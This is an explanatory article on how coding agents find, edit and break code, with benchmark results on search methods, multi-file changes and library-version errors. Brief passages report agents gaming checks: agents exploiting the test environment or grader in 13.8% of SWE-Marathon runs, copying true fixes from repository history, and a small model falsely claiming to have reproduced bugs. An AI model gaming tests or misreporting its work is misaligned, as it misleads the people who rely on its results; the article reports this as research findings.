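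His look at the near misses is more informative. In one, the agent was supposed to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure instead. A description of the repository would not have prevented that. The files did seem to help with a fact that an agent cannot easily guess. One project's file includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. When Claude could see the warning, it ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner, though that comparison covers only a handful of tasks.

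Instruction files also go out of date. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) mentions a README that gave three inconsistent counts of its own contents, and Thoughtworks warns that an agent that relies on an old index may bring back an interface the project has abandoned. Short files with a few project-specific facts and rules are therefore probably better than long descriptions of code that the agent can read.

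Both experiments counted a task as solved if hidden tests passed, and Gloaguen and colleagues designed their tests to accept any working solution. A file that helped an agent follow a project's naming rules would not change this score, even if it made the maintainers more willing to accept the patch.

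## Can agents find the code that matters?

An instruction file can describe how to run a project's tests, but it cannot list in advance the code that each new task will involve, so the agent has to find that code itself. For the Django username bug, the agent can find the code with one search if it knows that Django's two username checkers are called `ASCIIUsernameValidator` and `UnicodeUsernameValidator`. It has much less information to search with if the user has noticed only that a username can end in a newline (a line break).

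### Three ways to search code

The simplest tool is grep, which lists every line that contains a given piece of text. Suppose the codebase has 100 files and the word "username" appears in 20 of them. Searching for it returns many irrelevant lines. "Newline" appears in only four files, but the file with the checkers isn't one of them, because the faulty pattern contains a dollar sign rather than the word "newline".

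BM25, a formula from the design of search engines, ranks files by how well they match all the words in a query. For each query word, a file earns

IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

and its score is the sum over all the words. Here f is the number of times the word appears in the file, L is the file's length, and A is the average length of all files. The constants k and b are usually about 1.2 and 0.75. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long files get less credit for the same number of matches. IDF is a weight that is higher for rarer words. If n of N files contain the word,

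IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

In the example, this weight is 1.59 for "username" and 3.11 for "newline". Suppose all files are equally long, so the bracket containing b equals 1. If the checkers' file contains "username" four times, it scores 1.59 × 4 × 2.2 / 5.2, or about 2.7. A file of functions for wrapping long lines of text, which contains "newline" six times, scores 3.11 × 6 × 2.2 / 7.2, or about 5.7. BM25 ranks the wrong file higher because that file contains the rarer word.

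Embeddings make it possible to search by meaning. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a piece of text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Its developers train it so that a function and a description of what the function does get similar vectors. The search tool computes a vector for every function in advance and compares each one with the vector of the query, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

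similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

In a simplified example, each vector has only two numbers, one for how much a text concerns user accounts and one for how much it concerns text processing. The bug report might get (0.8, 0.6), a username checker (0.6, 0.8) and a line-wrapping function (0, 1). These vectors all have length 1, so the report's similarity to the checker is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and its similarity to the line-wrapping function is 0.6. This time the checker ranks higher. Real vectors have many more numbers, and people usually can't say what any single one stands for.

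A single vector per function can blur details such as an exact name. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests colgrep, a search tool that keeps a vector for every token instead. To score a function, colgrep takes each query token's similarity to the closest token in the function and adds up these values.

A graph search follows the connections between pieces of code. The graph has a node for each file, class and function, and a link wherever one contains, imports, calls or inherits from another. From a username checker, one link leads to the general pattern-matching class and another to Django's standard user class, which uses the checker. An agent can reach both without guessing any of the words in them. But it needs a starting point, so another search has to find the checker first. Like a language server, a graph can also miss connections that exist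 only while the program runs, such as a website's choice of user class, which is written as ordinary text in its settings file.

### When the right file doesn't resemble the issue

Gu and colleagues describe a case where BM25 failed on Chart.js, a JavaScript charting library. With the text of an issue as the query, BM25 ranked files about the charts' scales near the top, but the fix belonged in the files that handle bars, `element.bar.js` and `controller.bar.js`.

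Gu and colleagues argue that retrieval is harder for code than for ordinary question answering, because useful code may share almost no words with the task, while a passage that answers a question usually shares some with it. For example, someone writing a shortest-path search for a social network could learn from the one in a navigation app, even though the two programs use different names for nearly everything.

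*Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) counts a file as relevant if the agent needs to read it next, whether or not it resembles the query. For example, an error message may name a test when the cause is in another file, or a reviewer may comment on one file because it breaks a rule defined in another. The benchmark contains 345 such cases from 25 repositories, including some where the search must find the tests related to a change and some where it must find other files affected by an edit.

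The best method depended on the measure and the kind of task. One embedding model was best at placing the first needed file high in its list, while a larger version of the same model found more of the needed files in its top 20 than any other method. RepoMap, which ranks files by the structure of the code and uses no embeddings, fitted the largest number of needed files into 8,000 tokens.

In 50 further cases, the search should have returned nothing, for example because the fault was in a dependency or the user had made a mistake. Search tools return their closest matches anyway. Qin and Xie tried rejecting results below a confidence threshold, but this did not help in these cases. An agent that trusts the results could change code that was not at fault.

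### Searching one step at a time

Claude Code and Codex rely mainly on grep and similar keyword tools, as Hu, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *LARGER*. One advantage is that an agent can recover from a bad search. If searching for "newline" leads nowhere, it can try "username", notice `UnicodeUsernameValidator` in the user class, and search for that name. A single BM25 query doesn't allow this. Grep also avoids the setup and outdated indexes that make language servers awkward for agents.

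In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) recorded GPT-5.5 in Codex as it looked for the files to change in 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. About 69% of the items it opened for the first time had already appeared in the output of an earlier command. The researchers also tried to predict which new item the agent would open next. Three guesses based on its latest output included the right item 32.6% of the time, compared with 5.8% for three guesses based on the dependency graph. The agent mostly follows names it has just seen, so it may never reach a file that doesn't appear in its search results.

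Hu and colleagues tried to fix this by adding graph information to the results of ordinary searches. When a search finds the username checker, their system LARGER also lists closely connected code, such as the class that the checker inherits from. The agent doesn't have to learn a new tool or decide when to use it. They compared LARGER with other methods on LocBench, a set of 560 issues, and MuLocBench, which has 1,100 issues that involve several files. A method succeeded if its first five answers included every file that needed changing:

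| Method | Model | LocBench | MuLocBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | none | 49.3% | 24.5% |
| LocAgent, with separate graph tools | GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 25.7% |
| Codex | GPT-5.2 | 74.1% | 50.0% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.2% | 54.9% |
| LARGER | GPT-5.2 | 87.0% | 55.7% |

Codex beat BM25 by about 25 points on both sets. It also beat LocAgent, which had more information about the code but had to query it through special tools. LARGER did better still, and on MuLocBench it used about a third fewer tokens than Codex. When Hu and colleagues removed the graph information, LARGER's MuLocBench score fell to 48.2%, so the gain does seem to come from the graph. But LARGER's lead is much smaller on MuLocBench, and Claude Code nearly matched it there with a different model and no graph.

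### Do agents need more elaborate search?

*ContextBench* (2026) measures search separately from repair by comparing the code an agent looks at with the code it needed. Experienced developers started from the official fixes for 1,136 issues in 66 repositories and traced the functions, classes and variables that each fix depended on. They checked that this code was enough by having GPT-5 attempt the fix with nothing else.

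Recall is the share of the needed code that the agent looked at, and precision is the share of the code it looked at that was needed. F1 combines them for each task as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Five systems, all running on GPT-5, attempted 500 of the harder tasks. The search scores here are for whole files, averaged over tasks:

| System | Recall | Precision | F1 | Tasks solved |
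|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.682 | 0.709 | 0.634 | 47.2% |
| SWE-agent | 0.726 | 0.537 | 0.544 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | 0.733 | 0.400 | 0.463 | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | 0.717 | 0.336 | 0.403 | 51.2% |
| Agentless | 0.609 | 0.352 | 0.390 | 45.2% |

mini-SWE-agent, the simplest of the five, had the best F1. Three of the more elaborate systems found slightly more of the needed files but also read far more irrelevant ones. At the level of individual lines, mini-SWE-agent had the highest recall as well. Yet Prometheus, with the lowest precision for files, solved the most tasks. Its lead over mini-SWE-agent is 20 tasks out of 500, which could be chance, but reading extra files evidently did it little harm. F1 is therefore a poor guide to which agent will fix more bugs.

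A test of a prebuilt index gave a more favourable result. In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) switched the index on and off in SuperCoder, their company's harness, and changed nothing else. The index combines embeddings, a call graph and BM25, and after an edit it updates only the affected parts. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted 91 tasks in Go, Java and Python three times with each setup. The researchers also ran OpenCode, an agent that searches with a fast version of grep, for comparison.

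| Setup | A needed file among the first five | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| SuperCoder without the index | 44.3% | 41.9% |
| SuperCoder with the index | 84.5% | 50.4% |
| OpenCode | 75.3% | 45.3% |

The middle column shows how often at least one file that needed changing was among the first five to come up in the agent's work, not counting files that appeared only in the index's own results. The index clearly helped SuperCoder, and the extra solved tasks are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). The lead of SuperCoder with the index over OpenCode is less certain (p = 0.087 for tasks solved). Without the index, SuperCoder was much worse than OpenCode at finding files, although both could use grep, so part of the 40-point improvement may reflect a harness that works badly without its main search tool. Even so, SuperCoder with the index cost less per solved task than OpenCode, so an index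 may be worth using on large codebases.

Weak models gain the most from embeddings. Lasbordes and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, on 300 Python issues. Before any special training, it found 26% of the needed files with grep and 57% with colgrep, which searches using embeddings. The researchers then trained a separate version for each tool, which raised the results to 71% with grep and 73% with colgrep. colgrep also reduced the time and tokens per search, but the version trained on grep was much better at finding the right function, with an F1 of 25 against 10.

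In *RepoNav*, Chai, Li and colleagues (2026) saw a similar difference between larger models. Embedding search raised the older Qwen2.5-72B's score on finding files from 58.9% to 68.0%, while Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the seven models, went from 83.6% to 82.3%. Embeddings help mainly because the model doesn't have to guess the words a programmer used, and a capable model can probably guess them anyway. If so, results from small models overstate how much embeddings would help the best models of late 2026.

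### Is finding the file still the main obstacle?

In the SWE-bench Verified experiment, GPT-5.5 nearly always found the files that needed changing. In 94.0% of the tasks, it named every file that the official fix changed. Among the four projects with the most tasks, He and colleagues report rates of 93.5% for Django, 94.7% for SymPy, 88.6% for Sphinx and 91.2% for Matplotlib.

These tasks are also unusually favourable to agents. The projects are famous, and models can recall some of the fixes from training, as OpenAI's audit showed. Most of the fixes change only one or two files. Agents often did much worse on Qin and Xie's cases. Across 287 of them, Codex opened none of the needed files in 27 to 29% of cases, and another agent, built on an OpenAI model, opened none in 35%. That agent read only about three files per case, so more searching might have helped. On MuLocBench, Codex with GPT-5.2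 found 65% of the needed files, but it found all of them for only half of the issues. A model that finds most but not all of the files for a large change can still leave the codebase broken.

Another experiment suggests that a repair's success depends little on how good the list of files is. In *Scrouting*, NS, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had a small, 7-billion-parameter model explore each repository and write a short report naming the files that seemed relevant. A stronger model, nearly always Kimi K2.5, then received the report and attempted the fix. On 266 Python tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the reports named 57.5% of the needed files when the repair succeeded and 55.2% when it failed.

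This result suggests that a strong model doesn't depend much on the quality of its starting list. It doesn't show that finding code hardly matters, because the figures cover only what the small model reported, and Kimi could search the repository for the rest. NS and colleagues did not measure which files Kimi eventually found. The reports may have helped a little, since Kimi solved 3.8 percentage points more of the same tasks with them than without, but this difference could be due to chance. In 249 reports, the small model claimed to have reproduced the bug. The system reran the tests, found 174 of these claims false, and deleted them before Kimi saw the reports.

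The experiment with SuperCoder's index allows a rough estimate of how much better search could achieve. Let a be the chance that the agent solves a task when a needed file comes up among the first five, and c the chance when none does. If the index helps only by bringing up a needed file sooner, then

0.443a + 0.557c = 0.419 (without the index)

0.845a + 0.155c = 0.504 (with the index)

which gives a ≈ 0.54 and c ≈ 0.33. On these assumptions, an agent that always found a needed file early would still fail on about 46% of the tasks. The estimate is crude, because finding one needed file is easier than finding all of them, and an index may help in other ways. But Opus 4.7 evidently failed many tasks for reasons other than a slow start to its search.

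### The right file but the wrong function

After opening the right file, an agent must still find the right function, and a file may contain dozens. Chai and colleagues studied the cases in which seven models failed to name the right function on LocBench. In 44 to 58% of these failures, depending on the model, the agent had already reached the right file.

In one case from GitPython, a Python library for working with Git repositories, the search returned several helper functions, and the agent missed `Git.execute`, a function in the same file. Chai and colleagues call this premature anchoring. The agent settles on a prominent function near its search results and doesn't check what else the file contains. The search tool makes this more likely because it returns isolated snippets that don't show the rest of the file.

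Their system, RepoNav, uses the same search results but groups them by file. For each file, it shows the functions that match the query and a few that don't, and the agent can ask for a list of everything in the file. In the GitPython case, this made `Git.execute` visible. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share of issues with all the right functions among the first five answers rose from 62.3% with ordinary snippets to 68.9% with RepoNav. Simply giving the agent the tool for listing a file's contents raised it to 64.8%. The researchers measured token use on another model, where RepoNav used about twice as many tokens as the snippets.

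These scores compare the agent's answers with the functions that the official fix changed. Developers can often repair a bug in more than one place, so some of the "wrong" functions might have led to a working patch, but Chai and colleagues did not have the agents write patches. All the repositories were in Python. The study did not test the best models of late 2026, which may be better at checking the rest of a file before answering.

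### Misusing code that the agent has found

An agent can also misuse the right code after finding it. A 2023 study by Ding and colleagues found that models tended to misuse retrieved code even when the researchers supplied the right pieces. In an example that Gu and colleagues take from the study, a model used the name `convert_camel_to_snake`, based on the name of a test, instead of `camel_to_snake`, even though this conflicted with the rest of the code. Gu and colleagues attribute the error partly to incomplete retrieval, since more examples of the real name would have made the conflict clearer.

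That model completed the code in a single attempt. A current agent would probably catch this mistake, because the test would fail with an error when the code called `convert_camel_to_snake`, which doesn't exist. The agent would then find the real function by searching for the shorter name. Running the code is an easy way to catch this kind of error, which is one reason an agent with a shell doesn't need a perfect search.

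Agents can also misuse the code they find without causing an error. In *ContextBench*, agents running on much newer models often looked at code that the fix required, then failed to keep track of it or use it in the patch. The same failure could happen with the username bug. Both checkers are in one file, so an agent that opens it finds all the code it needs to change. If the agent corrects only the checker for English letters, and the tests it runs cover only that checker, every test will pass even though names in any other alphabet can still end in a line break.

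## Can agents make changes that span a codebase?

The username fix changes two lines in one file. Suppose the owners of a Django website want people to sign in with an email address instead. The sign-in page needs only a small change. But the password-reset page also asks for a username, the script that imports accounts creates them without an email address, and another team's weekly report lists customers by username. All three worked before the sign-in page changed, and now each needs an edit too.

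Some of those edits depend on an early decision. Suppose a few couples on the site share an email address. If the agent requires a separate address for every account, it has to sort out those couples' accounts before it changes the database. If it allows shared addresses, the sign-in page needs a way to determine which account the visitor means. The reset page and the import script also depend on this choice, so an agent that reverses it thirty edits later has to redo much of the work.

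Tests catch only some of these problems. They mostly check what the software was already supposed to do, and the other team's report may be in a repository that the agent never opens. Similarly, the models gave Astropy a reader for a new file format but no writer. A test of the reader passes whether or not a writer exists, so nobody may notice the omission until a user tries to save a file in that format.

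### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each edit wrong with probability p, and suppose the errors are independent, so that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely. The probability that all n edits are correct is then

P = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Error rate per edit | 10 edits | 50 edits | 200 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |

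Testing and correction can move an agent from one row to another. If an agent gets 1% of its edits wrong, but tests catch nine out of ten mistakes and it fixes all of those, its error rate falls to 0.1%. Its chance of making 200 edits without an error then rises from 13% to 82%. Switching to a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes would give the same improvement.

Real edits are not independent, though. Renaming a function in 200 files is one decision, which a script can apply everywhere, and a mistake in the script will probably make the first test run fail. Long mechanical changes are therefore safer than the table suggests. Other changes are riskier than it suggests, because a poor design can spoil dozens of later edits while every test passes, and repairing one mistake can introduce another. Agents also sometimes undo their own correct edits, which the formula does not account for.

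### Implementing a whole release

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) contains 48 tasks made from the release histories of seven Python projects. The agent receives the code of one version, the release notes of the next, and the text of any issues and pull requests the notes link to. It must make all the changes the notes describe. The official changes average 610 lines in 21 files, compared with 33 lines for a fix in the original SWE-bench.

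GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but only 22.9% of those in SWE-EVO. Codebase size can't explain the drop, because SWE-EVO's codebases average 78,000 lines, less than a fifth of the SWE-bench average. At ten tokens a line, most of them would fit in a context window of a million tokens.

Much of the drop could come from combining many changes into one task. Tasks that no model solved combined about 15 pull requests on average, while the easiest group averaged fewer than two. An agent that solves 72.8% of single issues would have about a 20% chance of solving five independent issues in a row, and less than a 1% chance of solving fifteen. So GPT-5.2 may have been no worse at each change than it was on SWE-bench Verified, but it rarely completed a long list of changes without missing something.

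To give credit for partial progress, Le and colleagues also calculate a Fix Rate for each task:

Fix Rate = repaired tests / tests that the release should repair, if every test that passed before still passes

Fix Rate = 0, if any of those tests now fails

Fix Rate is the fraction of failing tests that a patch repairs, or 0 if the patch breaks any passing test. A patch that repairs 60 of 80 failing tests and breaks nothing scores 0.75. In the OpenHands harness, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B each solved one of the 48 tasks, but GPT-4.1's average Fix Rate was 4.65%, compared with 2.08% for GPT-OSS-120B. Fix Rate gives every test the same weight, so a feature with 50 tests counts 50 times as much as a security fix with one. It also doesn't measure code quality.

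Each task is worth two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Le and colleagues name GPT-5.4 as the best model, with 25% (95% confidence interval 15% to 39%), but their results also include a higher score, 39.6% for the Chinese model GLM-4.7 in the SWE-agent harness. GLM-4.7 solved only 4.2% in the OpenHands harness, so changing its harness affected the score more than most changes of model did. Neither model is among the best of late 2026, which would probably do better.

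A model that classified the failed runs attributed over 60% of GPT-5's failures to not following the release notes correctly, though nobody has checked its classifications against human ones. If they are correct, the errors often began before GPT-5 wrote any code.

### SWE-bench Pro, a year later

The tasks in SWE-bench Pro are smaller than a release but larger than a typical bug fix. The official solutions average 107 lines in 4.1 files. Deng and colleagues added a list of requirements to each issue, and named the functions to create when the tests depend on those names. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, partly because the tests then rejected valid solutions that used other names.

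These runs had a spending limit of $2 a task. In the paper's main results, GPT-5 reached 41.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 43.6%. The first scores that Scale Labs, the research arm of the company behind the benchmark, published were lower still. The table shows how the best scores have changed since:

| Date | Tasks | Harness | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 731 public | Scale's | 23.3% (GPT-5) |
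| June 2026 | 731 public | Anthropic's | 80.3% (Claude Fable 5) |
| November 2026 | 731 public | Anthropic's | 93.0% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| November 2026 | 731 public | Scale's | 61.5% (Muse Spark 1.1) |
| September 2025 | 276 private | Scale's | 17.8% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| June 2026 | 276 private | Scale's | 47.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The June score for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. The 93.0% is Anthropic's average over five runs on the public tasks of Deng and colleagues. Scale runs every model in the same harness, but its best score on these tasks is hard to compare with Anthropic's. GPT-5.4 ranks second in Scale's results, which suggests that Scale has not tested the strongest recent models. The private tasks come from code that Deng and colleagues obtained from startups, so models are less likely to have seen it in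 training. Opus 4.6 is well behind the current models, so its 47.1% may be a poor guide to how Fable 5.2 would do.

The public tasks have some of the same weaknesses as SWE-bench Verified. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, describes changing the official test setup to stop agents from copying the true fix from the repository's history. CodingFleet's *SWE-bench Pro Explained* (2026), a vendor's guide, cites an audit that found 32% of the grader's verdicts were wrong. If that figure is right, a score of 93% is as hard to explain as the 97% on SWE-bench Verified, unless most of the grader's errors are faulty patches it accepted.

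Agents may also have less trouble now with changes that span several files. In 2025, Deng and colleagues found that success rates fell sharply as the number of files to change rose. When Bhola and colleagues tested the more recent Claude Opus 4.7 with their code index, it solved 52.7% of tasks whose official fix changed one file, 55.6% of those that changed two and 42.0% of those that changed three or more. The groups had only 46, 18 and 27 tasks, so the decline is uncertain, but it is not steep.

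### Features that take hundreds of lines

DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, tests models on adding features that people invented for the test, so there is no official solution for a model to remember. One task is to extend the programming language ABS so that a programmer can take, for example, every third item from a list. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, solutions need about 5.5 times as many lines of code as those in SWE-bench Pro, which would put them at roughly 590 lines. The prompts are brief, and the tests accept many different solutions.

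GPT-5.5 solved 70% of these tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58%. The Decoder reports SWE-bench Pro scores of 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8. One model did better on the longer tasks and the other did worse by about as much, so length alone doesn't seem to make a task much harder. The official changes in SWE-EVO are about as long as DeepSWE's solutions, yet GPT-5.4 solved only a quarter of those tasks. The models and harnesses differ, but writing 600 lines for one feature seems easier than correctly making a dozen unrelated changes that total 600 lines.

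Models score lower on other recent tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 32.4% for Fable 5.1 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. According to the newsletter Generative AI, FrontierCode is a measure of production-grade work created by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks that are far longer than any of these. An attempt used 27.2 million tokens on average, about 25 times as many as Claude Opus 5 used for a task in SWE-bench Verified. The longest attempt used 877 million. The best agents of June 2026 solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

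### Losing a correct fix

Agents sometimes find the right code, fix it and then break the fix. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16,758 agent runs with the official fixes. In two of the three harnesses, the five stronger models, including GPT-5, had edited the right functions in 60 to 69% of their failed runs on SWE-bench Verified.

The researchers then sorted 914 such failures from one harness, SWE-agent. In a third of them the agent's logic was wrong. In another 40% it had abandoned or damaged its own progress, which Kim and colleagues call coherence collapse. This took two forms:

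- **Thrashing** (29% of the 914). The agent tried at least three edits to the right file, and none survived in the final patch. In one Django task, GPT-5 had to correct how the software interprets two-digit years in web dates. It edited the right code twice. Two more edits failed because the text they should have replaced was no longer there. GPT-5 then gave up on that file and changed an unrelated one.
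- **Corruption** (11%). The agent came close to the official fix and then damaged it. Another Django task needed a check to run only if a text field had a maximum length. At step 34, Qwen3-32B wrote exactly the official fix. Fourteen steps later it made the same fix again, this time replacing a larger block of text, and deleted a neighbouring line that the field needed.

In five runs, the agent wrote code that matched the official fix, then broke it with later edits. Kim and colleagues submitted those five intermediate versions to the official grader, and all passed.

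Thrashing accounted for 10.5% of failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9% in the longest. A crowded context window may contribute to the increase, but agents that thrash also take longer, so thrashing could be making those runs long. Corruption stayed at 10 to 11% regardless of run length, so long context can't be its main cause.

One remedy is to save a checkpoint whenever the tests pass and return to it if later edits break something. This would have rescued the five runs, but only with the benchmark's hidden tests. An agent doesn't have those, so it would first need to write a good test of its own. Running the tests after every relevant edit could also require 10 to 40 times as many test runs. The official fixes in this study changed only 1.4 files on average, so the study provides little direct evidence of how often agents damage their own work during a change to twenty files.

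*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a longer job that went wrong in a similar way. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair Astropy's code for FITS, a file format for astronomical images, and generate a catalogue of test images. Six of the images were deliberately malformed to check that the library rejects them, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. It repaired the library correctly, but then ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. The agent later made new malformed files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents differed from the originals. Starting over restored the original files but discarded the finished repairs, and all 26 restarts failed in some way.

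The system in *AgentRewind* returns to an earlier point in the run instead. With GPT-5.4 in a simple harness, this raised one score from 62.2 to 87.8 and another from 81.4 to 94.3. Ordinary version control would also have restored the six files if the agent had noticed the damage.

### Code that works but that maintainers reject

Project maintainers may also reject patches that pass the tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR found that maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written patches that had passed. These were small changes, with official fixes averaging about 17 lines. A 600-line patch gives a reviewer more to object to, though METR did not test this.

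Patches from different models were rejected for different reasons. Claude 4 Opus was accepted hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected patches passed the tests and failed only on style or the project's standards. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker. METR does not regard the rejections as a fundamental limit. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the problems. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which would normally be a reason to send a patch back.

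Duplicated code is a quality problem that becomes more likely as a codebase grows. An agent that doesn't find the site's existing function for checking email addresses may write a second one for the import script. Both functions may work and pass every test, but if someone later fixes a fault in one, the other may still have it. Django's username bug was an example, since two checkers contained the same faulty pattern. SWE-EVO and SWE-bench Pro grade patches only by tests, so their scores don't measure how often agents duplicate code.

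### Rewriting old systems and building new ones

Agents have nonetheless made some very large changes. According to CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 Complete Review* (2026), the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to migrate 50 million lines of Ruby code in one day, a job estimated to take a full team more than two months.

The model's cost would not have been an obstacle. At ten tokens a line, the code comes to 500 million tokens. At Fable 5's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, reading every line once would cost about $5,000 and rewriting every line about $25,000. Agents reread text many times, which adds to the cost, but a migration usually changes only some of the lines. It is harder to judge how much work the agent saved without knowing how many hours engineers spent preparing and reviewing the migration, or how many defects they found afterwards.

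A migration is also easier to check than most large changes, because the program should do the same thing afterwards as before. Engineers can give the old and new versions the same input and investigate any difference. Much of the work consists of the same few edits repeated in many places, and the independence formula underestimates how often such changes succeed.

Building a new system from a precise specification has some of the same advantages. A new program has no existing accounts to convert and no other team's report to break. The agent chooses the names and conventions, so it can't violate unwritten ones. If it finds a serious flaw in the design, it can start again without disturbing anybody. With a thorough set of tests, it can also catch most of its mistakes in time to fix them. An old system often lacks such tests, and some of its requirements, like the five-second pause that keeps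 a bank from rejecting payments, may not be written down.

This would explain why agents can do well on long, self-contained features and still fail at releases made up of many small changes. But nobody has compared the two kinds of work using the same model, the same amount of code and equally good tests, so the explanation is still a plausible guess. Once people start using a new program, their habits and data also limit what later changes may do, as they do with an older program.

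Strong tests help only if the agent can't get around them. In *SWE-Marathon*, agents tried to exploit the test environment or the grader in 13.8% of runs, even though the benchmark's developers had reviewed the tests for loopholes and added several layers of checks. Anyone who has an agent write a large program and judges it only by its tests would need similar precautions.

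## Why do models write code for the wrong library version?

An agent can follow every convention in a codebase and still write code that fails, because the libraries it calls keep changing. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how PyTorch, a machine learning library, twice renamed its function for finding the best approximate solution to a set of equations. In August 2019, PyTorch 1.2 deprecated `torch.gels` in favour of `torch.lstsq`, meaning that the maintainers advised against using the old name and planned to remove it. In June 2021, PyTorch 1.9 deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`.

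A model trained on code from different periods may write a call that is correct for another version of the library but wrong for the one in use. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) calls this an anachronistic error.

### How training mixes versions

A model learns to write code by predicting the next token in a huge amount of text, including public code written over many years. Some of that code calls `torch.lstsq` and some calls `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Source files rarely include the PyTorch version they need, because projects record it in a separate list of dependencies, if at all. So the model learns which calls are common in which contexts, but gets little information about which versions each call works in.

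A simplified formula shows what this does to the model's output. Models don't compute this sum explicitly, but their predictions behave roughly as if they averaged over the versions v that the code might be using:

P(call | code so far) = Σ P(v | code so far) × P(call | v, code so far)

Suppose the code so far gives no hint of the version, and 60% of the similar code in the training data used the old name. The model gives the old name a probability of 60%. If the model always picks the most likely token, as it does in many coding experiments, it writes the old name every time, even though only 60% of the similar training code did.

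Code written for older versions of a library has had longer to accumulate, while a new release starts with none. Developers also often leave outdated calls in place. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which developers eventually upgraded only 22% of them. Ordinary text in training data is often outdated too. *Dated Data* (2024) reports that over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in one large training set were old versions, even though the set also included a recent copy of the encyclopedia. The same is probably true of web pages about programming, though that paper did not examine code.

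New usage is sometimes more common than old usage, however. Wang and colleagues searched open-source Python projects for 145 deprecated functions and their replacements, and found 9,022 pieces of code that used a deprecated function and 19,103 that used a replacement. The seven models they tested still chose the deprecated function in 25 to 37% of the cases where they chose either one.

The models' choices depended heavily on the surrounding code. They chose the old form 70 to 90% of the time when continuing code whose author had gone on to use it, but only 9 to 18% of the time when the author had gone on to use the new form. These were small or early models, the best known being GPT-3.5, so the exact rates are out of date. But imitating the surrounding code is still a sensible default, and usually the right one in a project that stays on an old release. It becomes a problem when the task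 is to move the project to a new release, because all the surrounding code was written for the old one.

The models also chose deprecated calls more often when the surrounding code looked much the same before and after the change. In Transformers, a library for language models, old and new code shared many variables and function calls, and the models chose the deprecated form in roughly 40 to 100% of cases. They did so in less than 20% of cases in NumPy, a library for numerical calculations, where old and new code had much less in common.

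### Finding the version, knowing it and keeping to it

To write code for the right library version, a model has to find out which version the project uses, know what that version offers, and keep to it in every call.

Gu and colleagues point out that the version number may be in a configuration file or a comment, and that in the worst case the model must infer it from the calls in the code. Some code works in several versions, so even the calls may not be enough to identify the right one. An agent with a shell can usually get the version from the package manager, but it may not do so. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that didn't check, although it had a shell and web search. Its task was to repair a testing tool for Django in a project that used an old Django release. The agent assumed a much newer release, 5.2, and based its web searches on that. It then rewrote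 a setup function to belong to the whole class of tests, as in newer code, but the old release needed the function to store information on each individual test, so the tests failed.

Gu and colleagues give an example from Next.js, a framework for building websites in JavaScript. A user's site stopped with the error "NextRouter was not mounted". The site used the App Router, the newer of two systems for moving between pages, so it had to import the function `useRouter` from `next/navigation` instead of `next/router`. Claude 3.7 tried several other fixes but never identified this one. Both modules have a function called `useRouter`, so the name alone didn't show which import was needed.

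A model may also be given the version without having learned what it contains. In an example from *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025), the task was to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of seaborn, a plotting library, and set how strongly the chart smooths the data. GPT-4o mini used the parameter `bw`, but the right parameters in that version were `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

A model has trouble keeping to one version when it has learned two that look alike. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Its enthusiasts wrote a library of more than half a million lines in Lean 3, then had to convert all of it for Lean 4, which is largely incompatible with Lean 3 and had its stable release only in September 2023. Gu and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini for a Lean 4 proof that the first n positive integers add up to n(n + 1)/2. The prompt named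 Lean 4 and gave the opening line, but the model answered with Lean 3 syntax. They suspect that models had been trained on far more Lean 3 code than Lean 4 code.

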